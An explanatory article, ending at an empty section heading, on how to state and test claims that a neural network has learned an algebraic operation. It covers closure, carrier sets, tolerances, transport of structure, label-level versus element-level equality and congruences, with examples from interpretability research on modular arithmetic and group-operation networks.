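# Checking claims that a neural network has learned an associative, symmetric or idempotent operation

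## What it means to say that a network has learned an algebraic operation

A binary operation is a rule that takes two elements of a set and returns one element of the same set. Addition of whole numbers is a binary operation, and so is joining two words end to end. Algebra classifies operations by their laws, which are equations that must hold for all elements, such as x\*y = y\*x, where \* is the operation. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed this vocabulary to describe neural networks. They write, for example, that a network trained on arithmetic tables has learned a group, or that a layer that merges many vectors into one acts as a monoid. Taken literally, such a claim means that particular equations hold, and anyone who can run the network can check them.

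### Operations and their tables

The set on which an operation acts is its carrier set. If the carrier set is finite, a grid called the operation table, or Cayley table, can show every result. The row gives the first input and the column gives the second. For example, addition modulo 5 on the numbers 0 to 4 adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 5, so the entry in row 3, column 4 is 2.

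| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These 25 cells fully define the operation. Every cell holds a number from 0 to 4, so any output can also serve as an input. This condition, called closure, is part of the definition of a binary operation and is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebra* (2007) gives an example where it fails. Joining two words of odd length always produces a word of even length, so joining is not an operation on the set of odd-length words.

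### The laws and the structures built from them

| Term | Requirement | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutative | x\*y = y\*x for all x and y | addition modulo 5 | subtraction modulo 5: 3 − 1 = 2, but 1 − 3 = 3 |
| Associative | (x\*y)\*z = x\*(y\*z) for all x, y and z | addition modulo 5 | subtraction modulo 5: (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, but 3 − (1 − 1) = 3 |
| Idempotent, for a two-input operation | x\*x = x for all x | taking the larger of two numbers | addition modulo 5: 3 + 3 = 1 |
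| Idempotent, for a map | f(f(x)) = f(x) for all x | rounding down: 2.7 goes to 2, and 2 stays at 2 | changing the sign: 3 goes to −3, and −3 back to 3 |
| Identity element | an element e with e\*x = x\*e = x for every x | addition modulo 5, with e = 0 | subtraction modulo 5: x − 0 = x, but 0 − 1 = 4 |
| Semigroup | a carrier set with an associative operation | positive whole numbers under addition | whole numbers under subtraction |
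| Monoid | a semigroup with an identity element | words under joining, if the empty word counts | positive whole numbers under addition, for want of 0 |
| Group | a monoid in which every x has an inverse, a y with x\*y = y\*x = e | 0 to 4 under addition modulo 5 | 0 to 4 under multiplication modulo 5: nothing times 0 gives 1 |

If an operation is commutative, its table is visibly symmetric across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Associativity produces no such visible pattern, so one has to check it by working through the triples of elements.

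Neither associativity nor commutativity implies the other. Joining strings of letters is associative, since "al", "geb" and "ra" make "algebra" however they are grouped, but it is not commutative. The operation x\*y = x² + y² modulo 5 is commutative but not associative, since (2\*0)\*0 = 4\*0 = 1 while 2\*(0\*0) = 2\*0 = 4. Group operations need not be commutative either. The encyclopedia's example rearranges the letters of "dan". Swapping the left pair and then the right pair gives "and", but swapping the right pair first gives "nda".

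### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Some authors call a commutative two-input operation symmetric. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in the missing cells of operation tables. They describe x + y and x² + y² modulo 97 as symmetric in the order of the operands, but not x − y.

"Symmetric" can also describe a function of many inputs whose value does not depend on their order. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) calls such a function permutation-invariant and requires f(x₁, …, x_M) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(M)) for every permutation π of the M positions. The sum and the maximum of a list are both examples. For two inputs, this is the commutative law. For longer lists, applying a commutative operation repeatedly from left to right can still give a result that depends on the order. For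 example, x² + y² modulo 5 gives 1 on the list 2, 0, 0 and 4 on the list 0, 0, 2. If the operation is also associative, the result is the same for every order.

The remaining meaning concerns transformations of a single input. A classifier that gives a photograph the same label after a quarter turn is invariant under that rotation. A network that traces the outline of an object is equivariant if turning the photograph turns the outline with it. Neither network combines two elements, although the transformations usually form a group (quarter turns compose as numbers add modulo 4).

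The name "symmetric group" can also mislead. Mathematicians use it for the set of all permutations of n objects under composition, which is not commutative when n is three or more. A network that has learned composition in such a group perfectly has therefore learned an operation that is not symmetric in the sense used by Power and colleagues.

### How a network represents an operation

A network computes with lists of numbers, so its builders have to encode elements as numbers and decode the network's output back into elements. For a small carrier set, the usual encoding is the one-hot vector, which has one entry per element, with a 1 for the element it represents and 0 everywhere else. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, join the vectors for the two operands and feed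 the result to a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers. For addition modulo 5, the perceptron would take ten numbers and output five scores, one per element, and the element with the highest score would be the answer. Their transformers receive three tokens, or symbols from a fixed vocabulary: the first operand, the second operand and one that serves as an equals sign.

Power and colleagues gave their networks distinct abstract symbols instead of digits, so the symbols themselves carried no arithmetic information. For a network given only such symbols, multiplying 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5 is the same task as addition modulo 4, with the elements renamed. If 1, 2, 4 and 3 are written as 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, multiplying the numbers adds the exponents. Saying that the network has learned addition can therefore only mean that it has learned addition up to a renaming of the elements.

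Elements can also be images, say two photographs of handwritten digits, or real vectors, such as the internal activations that a layer merges. The output may be a class label or another vector, and that choice settles which laws one can even ask about. To compute (3 + 4) + 2, somebody has to feed the network's first output back in. With one-hot inputs this is easy enough: take the highest-scoring element and encode it again. But a network that takes two images and returns a digit lacks closure, because a digit label is not an image. It can be commutative. Whether it is associative is not yet a question, and will not be until someone supplies a way back from labels to images. (Vector outputs raise a different difficulty, since two vectors may differ and still carry the same class label, which is a weaker kind of equality.)

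### Target, learned operation and internal computation

When someone writes that a network's operation is associative, "operation" may mean any of three things. The target operation is the one that generated the training data. The learned operation is the function that the trained network computes, including its mistakes. The internal computation is the series of steps by which the network's layers turn an input into an output.

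Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 5 gets 24 of the 25 sums right but returns 1 for 4 + 3. If \* is the learned operation, then 3\*4 = 2 but 4\*3 = 1, so it is not commutative. It is not associative either, because (2\*2)\*3 = 4\*3 = 1 but 2\*(2\*3) = 2\*0 = 2. A network can therefore be 96% accurate and still break both laws, even though addition modulo 5 obeys them. Conversely, a network that returns 0 for every pair obeys both laws but gets 20 of the 25 sums wrong.

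The network's internal computation is a separate question, because different algorithms can produce the same table. A network could store a list of 25 answers. It could also use trigonometry, and networks trained on modular addition do tend to place each number at an angle on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms that start from this representation. In the "Clock", the network adds the two angles, which gives another point on the circle. In the "Pizza", it adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point inside a disc of twice the radius. The paper claimed that networks of similar design learn different algorithms.

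Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They took trained models of both kinds from the earlier paper's public code, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape each group traces over all pairs of numbers modulo 59. In both the Clock and Pizza models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was the same disc. The researchers conclude that both designs implement one algorithm. Both sides agree that the target is addition and that the networks add, but they disagree about the internal computation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe a similar disagreement over networks trained on group multiplication.

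Two networks can use the same algorithm but implement it differently. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the algorithm from the circuit, which is how the neurons implement it. On addition modulo 31, they changed only how the training procedure distributes its learning signal among the neurons. This spread the same periodic computation across about 254 effective neurons instead of about 154, in a layer of 256, and test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976.

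### What the claims are for, and what backs them

The most practical reason to want a network's operation to have an algebraic property is speed. If the operation is associative, then x₁\*x₂\*x₃\*x₄ equals (x₁\*x₂)\*(x₃\*x₄), and a computer can work out the two brackets at the same time, as *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) explains. Combining 1,024 elements this way takes 10 rounds instead of 1,023 successive steps. Without associativity, regrouping can change the answer. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) always uses the same grouping, so the result is at least well defined.

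A law also lets us predict some results from others. If an operation on five elements is commutative, 15 cells of its table determine the other 10. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a person who has never worked with 2,483,402 or 5,840,202 can still be sure that the order of adding them doesn't matter. They ask whether a network's competence extends to unfamiliar elements in the same way.

Others want to know the mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats a claim that a model understands something as a claim about the model's internal organisation. One of its examples is a circuit of 28 neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that handles sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Evidence about the learned operation is enough for someone who wants speed or prediction, but not for someone who wants the mechanism.

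Sometimes no experiment is necessary, because the designers wrote the operation down themselves. The memory layer in *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) updates its state h to a·h + b, and it merges two successive updates by the rule

(a₁, b₁) ⊗ (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂).

Both ways of grouping three updates give (a₃a₂a₁, a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃), so apart from rounding error, the rule is associative whatever values of a and b training produces. It is not commutative: (2, 1) followed by (3, 0) gives (6, 3), and the reverse order gives (6, 1). *ELSA* (2026) takes the same approach to attention, the step in which a transformer weighs its inputs against one another. It specifies the triples of quantities to combine and the operator that merges them, and states in a proposition whether the running form of the calculation is a monoid.

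An operation learned from examples comes with no formula to check, so its properties have to be measured. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and recorded how often its top-scoring answers for a + b and b + a matched. Under standard training, the network did not obey the commutative law on the training data until it began to generalize, long after it had fitted every training pair. This is possible because the training set can contain a pair without its mirror image. A test like this can produce a claim such as "f(a,b) = f(b,a) on 99% of held-out pairs", where held-out pairs are those not used in training. The claim specifies the function, the law, the cases and the success rate, so a second laboratory could run the same test and might get 60% instead.

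No measurement could contradict the claim that "the layer combines features like a monoid", because it doesn't specify which vectors make up the carrier set, which of them is the identity element, or how close two results must be to count as equal. Such wording can still express a clear design aim. Ong and Veličković (2022), in *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks*, observe that a well-behaved aggregator (the part of a graph neural network that merges messages from neighbouring nodes) is a commutative monoid over the network's internal vectors, and they use this observation to construct learnable operators that are commutative and associative. To report the same property as a finding about another trained aggregator, one would have to check the commutative monoid equations on vectors that aggregator actually produces.

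## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. A single pair with x\*y ≠ y\*x refutes commutativity, but few people would drop an algebraic claim about a network over one counterexample, because trained networks make mistakes and readers expect the laws to hold only roughly. A word like "group" or "monoid" also leaves open which elements the writer means and how they combine. A failed test therefore usually doesn't refute every reasonable reading of the claim.

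The complaint extends well beyond algebra. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that research into how networks reach their outputs relies too much on intuition, and that this had sometimes led to illusory progress. Lee, Liu and colleagues still find in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that many explanations of networks' internal mechanisms lack clear criteria for success or failure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) quotes a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi under which a mechanistic explanation is valid only if it yields testable predictions. Algebraic claims should meet this standard more easily than most because their laws are already equations, but the rest of the claim is harder to state in a testable form.

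### What to fix before testing

Suppose the builder of the earlier network, which adds modulo 5 correctly except that it returns 1 for 4 + 3, claims it is commutative. A colleague points out that it returns 2 for 3 + 4. The builder may have left six details of the claim unspecified, and could use any one of them to defend it.

The claim should specify the function down to its last step: which trained network, which layer's output, and whether the answer is the list of scores or the top-scoring element. Otherwise, a test may check a different function from the one the claim is about. Ong and Veličković observe that any two-input function f becomes commutative if one replaces it with the average of f(x, y) and f(y, x). If the builder averages the network's scores for the two orders and then picks the highest, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have to agree, even if the original network gives different answers.

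The builder could also shrink the carrier set to the numbers 0 to 3, where the network gets all 16 sums right and the law holds without exception. But three of those sums (1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1) equal 4, which is outside the set, so the numbers 0 to 3 are not a carrier set for this operation. This kind of change is harder to spot in a space of real vectors, where a phrase like "on well-formed inputs" may be enough to shrink the set. A membership rule that anyone can apply without looking at the network's answers prevents this.

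A claim about a rate also depends on the input distribution. If all 25 ordered pairs are equally likely, the violation rate is 8%, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) both fail. If 3 and 4 each make up only 1% of the numbers drawn, the rate for the same network is 0.02%. Lee and colleagues describe a real case of this dependence. Researchers used text in chat format to find a feature in a language model that was tied to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

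A narrow choice of inputs can also make two different operations look alike. On 0 and 1, multiplication and taking the smaller number have the same table, so a network that passes every test there could have learned either. The input 2 separates them, because the smaller of 2 and 2 is 2 but 2 × 2 is 4, so only taking the smaller number is idempotent. Lee and colleagues give a similar example from translation, where a neuron responds to doctors in toy data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may equally well represent "male", and it has to be tested on other sentences to find out which.

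The fourth detail is what counts as equal. The answers 1 and 2 are different elements, but they have the same class label if the label is "less than 3", so the builder could fall back on the weaker claim that the labels agree.

Vectors computed by a network are rarely exactly equal, so the claim needs a numerical tolerance. Without one, no result could refute "approximately commutative". The tolerance also has to suit the distance between distinct elements. A tolerance of 0.1 is strict if they lie 10 apart, but worthless if they lie 0.05 apart, because different elements would count as equal. In *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026) train a network to turn numbers into vectors, operators that add and multiply the vectors, and a decoder that turns a vector back into digits. They set the scale using each number's decoding radius, which is the largest distance a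 vector can be from the right position, in any direction, and still decode to that number. An error smaller than the radius doesn't change the decoded answer, but a larger one may change it to a neighbouring number.

The last thing to specify is what result would count as failure. Without a threshold set in advance, a builder who finds a violation rate of 8% can still write that the network is "largely commutative". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sets numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a claim that misses its threshold cannot be replaced unnoticed by a weaker one. It credits this practice with three of its most useful results, one of which was a negative answer to a conjecture. The builder can still propose the weaker claim, but it is a new claim and cannot be tested on the same data that suggested it.

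### Feeding outputs back in

Testing commutativity only requires comparing two outputs, but testing associativity also requires using outputs as inputs. Suppose a classifier f takes photographs of two handwritten digits and returns the last digit of their sum as a label. Since f accepts only photographs, it cannot take that label as an input, so the associative law is undefined for f rather than false.

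The associative law has a meaning here only if someone supplies a map c from labels back to photographs and defines a new operation, x∘y = c(f(x, y)). The simplest c stores one photograph per digit. Both groupings then have values, but these depend on the stored photographs as well as the classifier, so a test of the law tests both together. For the digits 3, 4 and 5, one grouping gives 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 + 5 = 12, whose last digit is 2. The other gives 4 + 5 = 9 and then 3 + 9 = 12, which also ends in 2. If the stored 7 is badly written and the classifier mistakes it for a 1, the first grouping gives 6 and the law fails, although it would hold with a neater 7.

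Other return paths have their own complications. Picking a random photograph of a 7 each time makes ∘ random, so the law would have to be stated in terms of probabilities. A generative network could draw the 7, but its errors would also affect the result.

The return path also affects which other laws can hold. With stored photographs, every output of ∘ is one of ten pictures. For any other photograph x, no e can satisfy e∘x = x, so the set of all photographs has no identity element under ∘, however accurate the classifier is. On the ten stored pictures, the stored 0 can be the identity. A claim that ∘ forms a monoid can therefore hold only on those ten pictures, or if we compare labels instead of pictures.

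A layer that takes two vectors of length 128 and returns a third of the same length may still not be closed, because the carrier set may be only a small part of the space. Ong and Veličković leave the carrier set of their learnable monoids implicit and expect the rest of the network to learn to produce vectors that belong to it. That is reasonable for building an aggregator, but it makes a claim about the operation hard to refute. Merged vectors may lie where no unmerged vector ever does, and a defender of the claim can dismiss any failure there by saying that those vectors are outside the carrier set. One way to specify the set is to start with the vectors that the network actually feeds to the layer, add the result of merging every pair, and repeat up to the depth at which the network uses the layer.

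Limits on the length of numbers cause a similar problem. Sadeghi and colleagues trained their model on decimal fractions of at most 25 digits, and they note that this set is not closed under addition or multiplication. The product of two 25-digit whole numbers, for example, can have 50 digits. A one-digit limit, which leaves the whole numbers from −9 to 9, shows the effect on associativity. Here 5 + (5 + (−3)) = 5 + 2 = 7 stays inside the set, but (5 + 5) + (−3) passes through 10, which lies outside, so that side of the law has no value. A tester could drop such triples, count them as failures or enlarge the set. Each option may give a different violation rate, so the choice has to be part of the claim.

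Sadeghi and colleagues limit their claims about the trained model to "admissible pairs", whose sum or product still fits. They count malformed outputs, such as numbers with a leading zero, as errors instead of excluding them from the score. Under these rules, the model's answers matched exactly in at least 99.9% of tests of closure, identity, associativity and distributivity, the law a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. Commutativity needed no test because the design of the operators guarantees it.

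They are just as careful with the word "field". Every nonzero element of a field has a multiplicative inverse, but 3 is a decimal fraction and its inverse, 1/3, is not. They therefore claim a field only for pairs of vectors, which represent a numerator and a denominator, and prove it only for an ideal model with zero training loss.

### Any set can be made into a group

A claim can name its carrier set exactly and still be empty, if it leaves the operation open. Let g be a bijection from a set X to a group G, that is, a one-to-one pairing of their elements, and write · for the group's operation. Now define an operation on X by

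x\*y = g⁻¹(g(x)·g(y)).

In words: translate both elements into the group, combine them there and translate the result back. This is associative, because

(x\*y)\*z = g⁻¹(g(x\*y)·g(z)) = g⁻¹((g(x)·g(y))·g(z)),

and x\*(y\*z) comes out as g⁻¹(g(x)·(g(y)·g(z))), which is the same thing, since · is associative. If e is the identity element of G, then g⁻¹(e) is the identity element of X, and the inverse of x is g⁻¹ applied to the inverse of g(x). So X is a group. Mathematicians call this transport of structure.

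Suppose the elements are the four classes of an image classifier: cat, dog, ship and truck. Let g map them to 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and let G be addition modulo 4. Then dog\*ship is truck, because 1 + 2 = 3, and truck\*ship is dog, because 3 + 2 = 5, which is 1 modulo 4.

| \* | cat | dog | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | cat | dog | ship | truck |
| **dog** | dog | ship | truck | cat |
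| **ship** | ship | truck | cat | dog |
| **truck** | truck | cat | dog | ship |

The table satisfies every law of a commutative group, with cat as the identity element, and can be written down without running the classifier. Another numbering works equally well. If ship is 0, cat 1, dog 2 and truck 3, then dog\*ship is dog. Numbering the classes 00, 01, 10 and 11 and adding digit by digit without carrying gives a group with a different structure. Every class is then its own inverse, whereas in the table above dog\*dog is ship.

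Any four objects form a group under some operation, so the claim "There is some operation under which these four classes form a group" was true before the network was trained. A test could refute the more specific claim that the operation this network computes on the classes is a group operation. A table for four elements has 16 cells with four possible entries each, which makes 4,294,967,296 possible tables, and only 16 of them are group tables.

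Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the external world but not its intrinsic character. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected that any collection of things has any given structure under some system of relations, provided it has the right number of members. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) sets out the proof, which applies transport of structure to relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that, on Newman's argument, we could discover only how many things the world contains. Russell conceded the objection in a letter to Newman. Newman's solution was to describe the structure that a definite, named relation produces.

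Votsis thinks the charge of triviality goes too far. Arithmetic alone gives the sum of 133 and 123, but someone who counts two piles of objects and gets that total still learns something about the piles. He argues that a structure found by observation is likewise informative, even if set theory alone could have supplied it. For networks, both positions lead to the same procedure, which is to record what the network returns for all 16 pairs. Finding that the result is one of the 16 group tables is then a discovery.

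The bijection itself can stay open in such a claim. To say that a network has learned addition modulo 4 up to a renaming is to say that some g satisfies g(x\*y) = g(x) + g(y) for the operation \* that the network computes, and for most tables no such g exists. The claim becomes empty when both g and \* are free. (Unconstrained maps between a network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm cause the same trouble.)

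Sadeghi and colleagues face this problem directly because they learn both the vectors and the operators. They acknowledge that if the operators could be any functions, every encoding that gives different numbers different vectors would satisfy their equations exactly. Their claim can still be refuted because the operators are small networks of a fixed design, tested on pairs that were absent from training. It failed in one comparison, where the same multiplication operator, given vectors from an encoder trained only to reproduce its input, got 29% to 44% of products right. With a hand-made code that has one slot per digit, it reached 99.95%. The operator seems to require a clean digit in each place, which is a more modest property than "isomorphic" might suggest.

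### Networks that are linear by construction

Some designers build the transport formula into the network. Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021), in *Abelian Neural Networks*, compute x∘y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y)), where φ is an invertible network, meaning that its input can always be recovered from its output. By the argument above, ∘ is a commutative group operation whatever parameters φ learns. Here the claim isn't empty, because the network computes ∘ itself, but it is a theorem about the design, so testing the laws could reveal only rounding error. Training can still fit the data badly. Multiplication on all the real numbers is not a group operation, since 0 has no inverse, and Abe and colleagues had to add a second design for cases like this.

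Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, do the same for linearity. A map f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(a·x) = a·f(x) for every number a, and ordinary neural networks are famously not linear. Their "Linearizer" places a matrix A between an invertible network g and its inverse:

f(x) = g⁻¹(A g(x)).

(The general version allows a different invertible network on each side.) They then use g to define a new addition and a new scaling:

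x ⊕ y = g⁻¹(g(x) + g(y)) and a ⊙ x = g⁻¹(a·g(x)).

For these operations, f is exactly linear. Applying f to x ⊕ y gives g⁻¹(A(g(x) + g(y))), because g cancels g⁻¹. Since A is a matrix, this equals g⁻¹(A g(x) + A g(y)), which is f(x) ⊕ f(y). The same argument shows that f preserves scaling.

Whether a function is linear can depend on which addition is used. On the positive numbers, let g be the natural logarithm and let A be multiplication by 2, so that f(x) = e^(2 ln x) = x². The new addition ⊕ is then ordinary multiplication, because ln x + ln y = ln(xy). Squaring is linear under ⊕. For example, f(2 ⊕ 3) = f(6) = 36, and f(2) ⊕ f(3) = 4 × 9 = 36. Squaring is not linear under ordinary addition, since f(2 + 3) = 25 but f(2) + f(3) = 13.

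The construction is useful because applying f a hundred times is the same as applying it once with A¹⁰⁰ in place of A. Berman and colleagues use this property to reduce an image generator that normally works in many small steps to a single step, and the one-step images differed from the multi-step ones by a mean squared error of only 0.0003. The design also makes f idempotent whenever A is. These properties don't determine how f behaves under ordinary addition. If x is a photograph and n is noise added to its pixels, then x + n is an ordinary sum, and we can't work out f(x + n) by adding f(x) and f(n).

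Calling a network linear for some unspecified g is also a weak claim, though it does exclude some functions, such as squaring on the whole real line. Squaring sends 2 and −2 to the same number but 3 to a different one. A linear map from the line to itself is either one-to-one or constant, and invertible functions on either side cannot change that, so none of them can make squaring linear. With inputs of two or more coordinates, however, Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer with two invertible networks can fit any finite dataset as closely as one likes, so no finite list of inputs and outputs could refute the claim. To test whether an existing network is linear in this sense, one would have to choose the invertible networks first, freeze them, and then compare the two sides of the equation on fresh inputs.

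### A vague claim rewritten

Specifying these details turns "the layer combines features like a monoid" into a claim that a test could refute. For a layer that merges messages in a graph neural network, a testable version might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and another researcher could reasonably use stricter ones, provided they choose them before the test.

| Detail | What the claim specifies |
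|---|---|
| Operation | the function m that the trained layer computes from two vectors of length 128, with its weights frozen and no averaging over the two orders |
| Carrier set | all vectors of length 128 whose coordinates lie within the ranges that the layer's inputs covered in training |
| Identity element | the vector e that the network uses for a node without neighbours |
| Input distribution | 10,000 triples of incoming vectors, drawn at random from graphs kept out of training |
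| Equality and tolerance | two vectors count as equal if they lie closer together than 5% of the median distance between two incoming vectors |
| Failure | in more than 1% of triples (x, y, z), the two groupings differ, m(e, x) or m(x, e) differs from x, or some result leaves the carrier set |

The claim is now that m behaves as a monoid operation on this carrier set, with a violation rate of at most 1%. If 240 of the 10,000 triples fail, the rate is 2.4% and the claim is false. The table includes the identity element to catch a layer that returns one constant vector. Such a layer would pass the associativity test, but m(e, x) would differ from almost every x.

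## Exact equality and equality of class labels

Whether a network obeys x\*y = y\*x can depend on the definition of equality. Suppose it returns 0.31 for one order of the inputs and 0.32 for the other. The outputs differ, but they are within 0.05 of each other and both round to 0, so a researcher could truthfully report either that the law failed for this pair or that it held.

Exact equality means that the two sides of a law are the same element. This is easy to check on a finite carrier set, and for vectors a computer can compare the stored numbers bit by bit. Equality within a tolerance means that the distance between the two sides is at most ε, where the researcher chooses both ε and the distance measure. Both are forms of element-level equality. Label-level equality compares only class labels. A labelling L assigns each element a label, such as the digit a photograph shows, and elements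 u and v count as equal if L(u) = L(v).

If a law holds exactly for elements, it also holds for their labels. The two sides of the law, u and v, are then the same element, so L(u) = L(v), because a function has only one value at each element. This is true for any law and any labelling, however coarse, provided the label depends only on the element. If two human annotators disagree about the same photograph, for example, u = v does not guarantee equal labels.

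The argument also fails for equality within a tolerance. The numbers 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart but round to different whole numbers, while 0.51 and 1.49 are 0.98 apart and both round to 1. So a law can hold within a tolerance and fail for the labels, or the other way round.

### Laws that hold only for the labels

Subtraction modulo 4 shows that a law can hold for every label without holding for the elements. Its operation table is as follows.

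| − | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a network has learned this table perfectly, and each number is labelled even or odd. x − y and y − x differ by 2(x − y), so they are the same element when 2(x − y) is a multiple of 4. This holds when x and y are both even or both odd, as in 8 of the 16 pairs. For associativity, (x − y) − z equals x − y − z, while x − (y − z) equals x − y + z. These differ by 2z, which is a multiple of 4 only when z is 0 or 2, so the law holds for 32 of the 64 triples. If all cases are equally likely, the violation rate is 50% for both laws.

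Whenever either law fails, the two sides differ by exactly 2. For example, 3 − 2 = 1 but 2 − 3 = 3, and (0 − 0) − 1 = 3 but 0 − (0 − 1) = 1. Adding 2 to a number never changes whether it is even or odd, so the labels agree for all 16 pairs and all 64 triples. The labels have a table of their own:

| − | even | odd |
|---|---|---|
| **even** | even | odd |
| **odd** | odd | even |

If we write 0 for even and 1 for odd, the operation on the labels is addition modulo 2, which forms a commutative group with "even" as its identity element. Someone who tested only the labels could report a commutative group, although subtraction modulo 4 is not even a semigroup.

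A map can also be idempotent on class labels without being idempotent on the elements themselves. Let f(x) = x + 2 modulo 4, and label each element as even or odd. Then f(f(x)) = x + 4 = x, which never equals f(x) = x + 2, so the idempotent law fails for all four elements. But adding 2 doesn't change whether an element is even or odd, so f(f(x)) and f(x) always have the same label. On the labels, f is the identity map, which is idempotent.

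With few labels, the two sides also often agree by chance, and with only one label, every law holds for every network. If two labels are equally common, unrelated outputs agree half the time. If 90% of outputs carry one label and 10% the other, unrelated outputs agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so a label-level score of 82% would be no evidence for the law.

### When the labels have an operation of their own

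In the even/odd example, the labels of x and y determine the label of x − y. A grouping of elements into classes is a congruence if replacing x or y with another member of its class never changes the class of x\*y. Even and odd form a congruence for subtraction modulo 4, because adding 2 to x or y changes x − y by 2 and so keeps it even or odd.

A congruence defines an operation • on the classes, called the quotient operation, by the rule [x] • [y] = [x\*y], where [x] is the class of x. The congruence condition guarantees that the result doesn't depend on which members one picks. Laws that hold for the elements also hold for the classes. For example, if \* is commutative, then [x] • [y] = [x\*y] = [y\*x] = [y] • [x].

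Many natural groupings are not congruences. Take addition modulo 4, and call 0 and 1 "low" and 2 and 3 "high". Then 0 + 1 = 1, so low plus low can be low, but 1 + 1 = 2, so it can also be high. Each combination of classes covers four pairs of numbers, and all of them give mixed results:

| + | low | high |
|---|---|---|
| **low** | low 3 times, high once | high 3 times, low once |
| **high** | high 3 times, low once | low 3 times, high once |

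Here there is no operation on labels to test, so it is meaningless to say that the network's operation on "low" and "high" is associative. The two sides of each law still always have the same label, because addition modulo 4 is commutative and associative on the numbers themselves.

A researcher could force an operation onto the labels by filling each cell with its more frequent result. This again produces addition modulo 2, which obeys both laws but gives the wrong class for 4 of the 16 pairs, so the laws would be properties of the researcher's table and not of the network.

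To test a trained network for a congruence, one can replace an input with another member of its class and count how often the class of the output changes. Varying one input at a time is enough. If replacing x alone or y alone never changes the class of the output, then replacing both cannot change it, because the two replacements can be made one after the other.

On a group, the only possible congruences are those that come from normal subgroups. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, consider any labelling s for which some rule M computes the label of a product from the labels of its factors, s(gh) = M(s(g), s(h)). The labels inherit associativity, an identity element and inverses from the group, so they form a group too. The elements that share the identity element's label form a normal subgroup N, which means that qN = Nq for every element q, where qN is the set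 of all products qn with n in N. The sets qN are the classes.

A weaker kind of labelling lets us follow a sequence of steps but not combine their labels. For example, suppose three cups stand in a row with a ball under the left one, and we label each of the six possible shuffles by where it moves the cup on the left. If the ball is now in the middle and we see the next shuffle in full, we know where the ball goes. But if we know only the labels of two shuffles, we may not know where the ball ends up after both. If the first moves the cup on the left to the middle and the second leaves the cup on the left in place, the second may leave all three cups alone or swap the middle and right ones. The ball ends up in the middle in one case and on the right in the other, so the two labels don't determine the label of the combined shuffle.

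### Networks that know the class but not the element

Zhang and Li found trained networks in both situations. They gave each network a sequence of 100 group elements and trained it to predict the running product after every step. One of the groups was A₄, the 12 even permutations of four objects. A normal subgroup divides A₄ into three classes of four elements, and the quotient operation on these classes is addition modulo 3.

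From position 17 onwards, one transformer predicted the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct element only 24.98% of the time, because it spread its probability almost evenly over the four members of the class. The same pattern appeared in a group of 24 elements with the same three-class quotient but eight elements per class, where accuracy within the correct class was close to one in eight. The same architecture, trained as a control on addition modulo 8, which is commutative, reached 99.26% accuracy on exact elements.

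On A₄, the network predicts the wrong element three times out of four but almost always predicts the right class label. Someone who measured only the labels would conclude that it had almost perfectly learned a commutative group, although A₄ is not commutative. When Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier inputs, the predictions at late positions hardly changed, so the network was mostly ignoring their order. They also proved that, for sequences of three or more elements, a model that ignores order can recover the group's largest commutative quotient but nothing finer.

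Recurrent networks, which update an internal state one input at a time, can resemble the cup example. On A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, all six networks that learned the task first went through a stage in which they accurately tracked 20 classes of three elements, while their exact accuracy was near one third. A₅ has no normal subgroups apart from itself and the one that contains only the identity element, so the 20 classes have no quotient operation to test for associativity.

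### Why a tolerance does not produce classes

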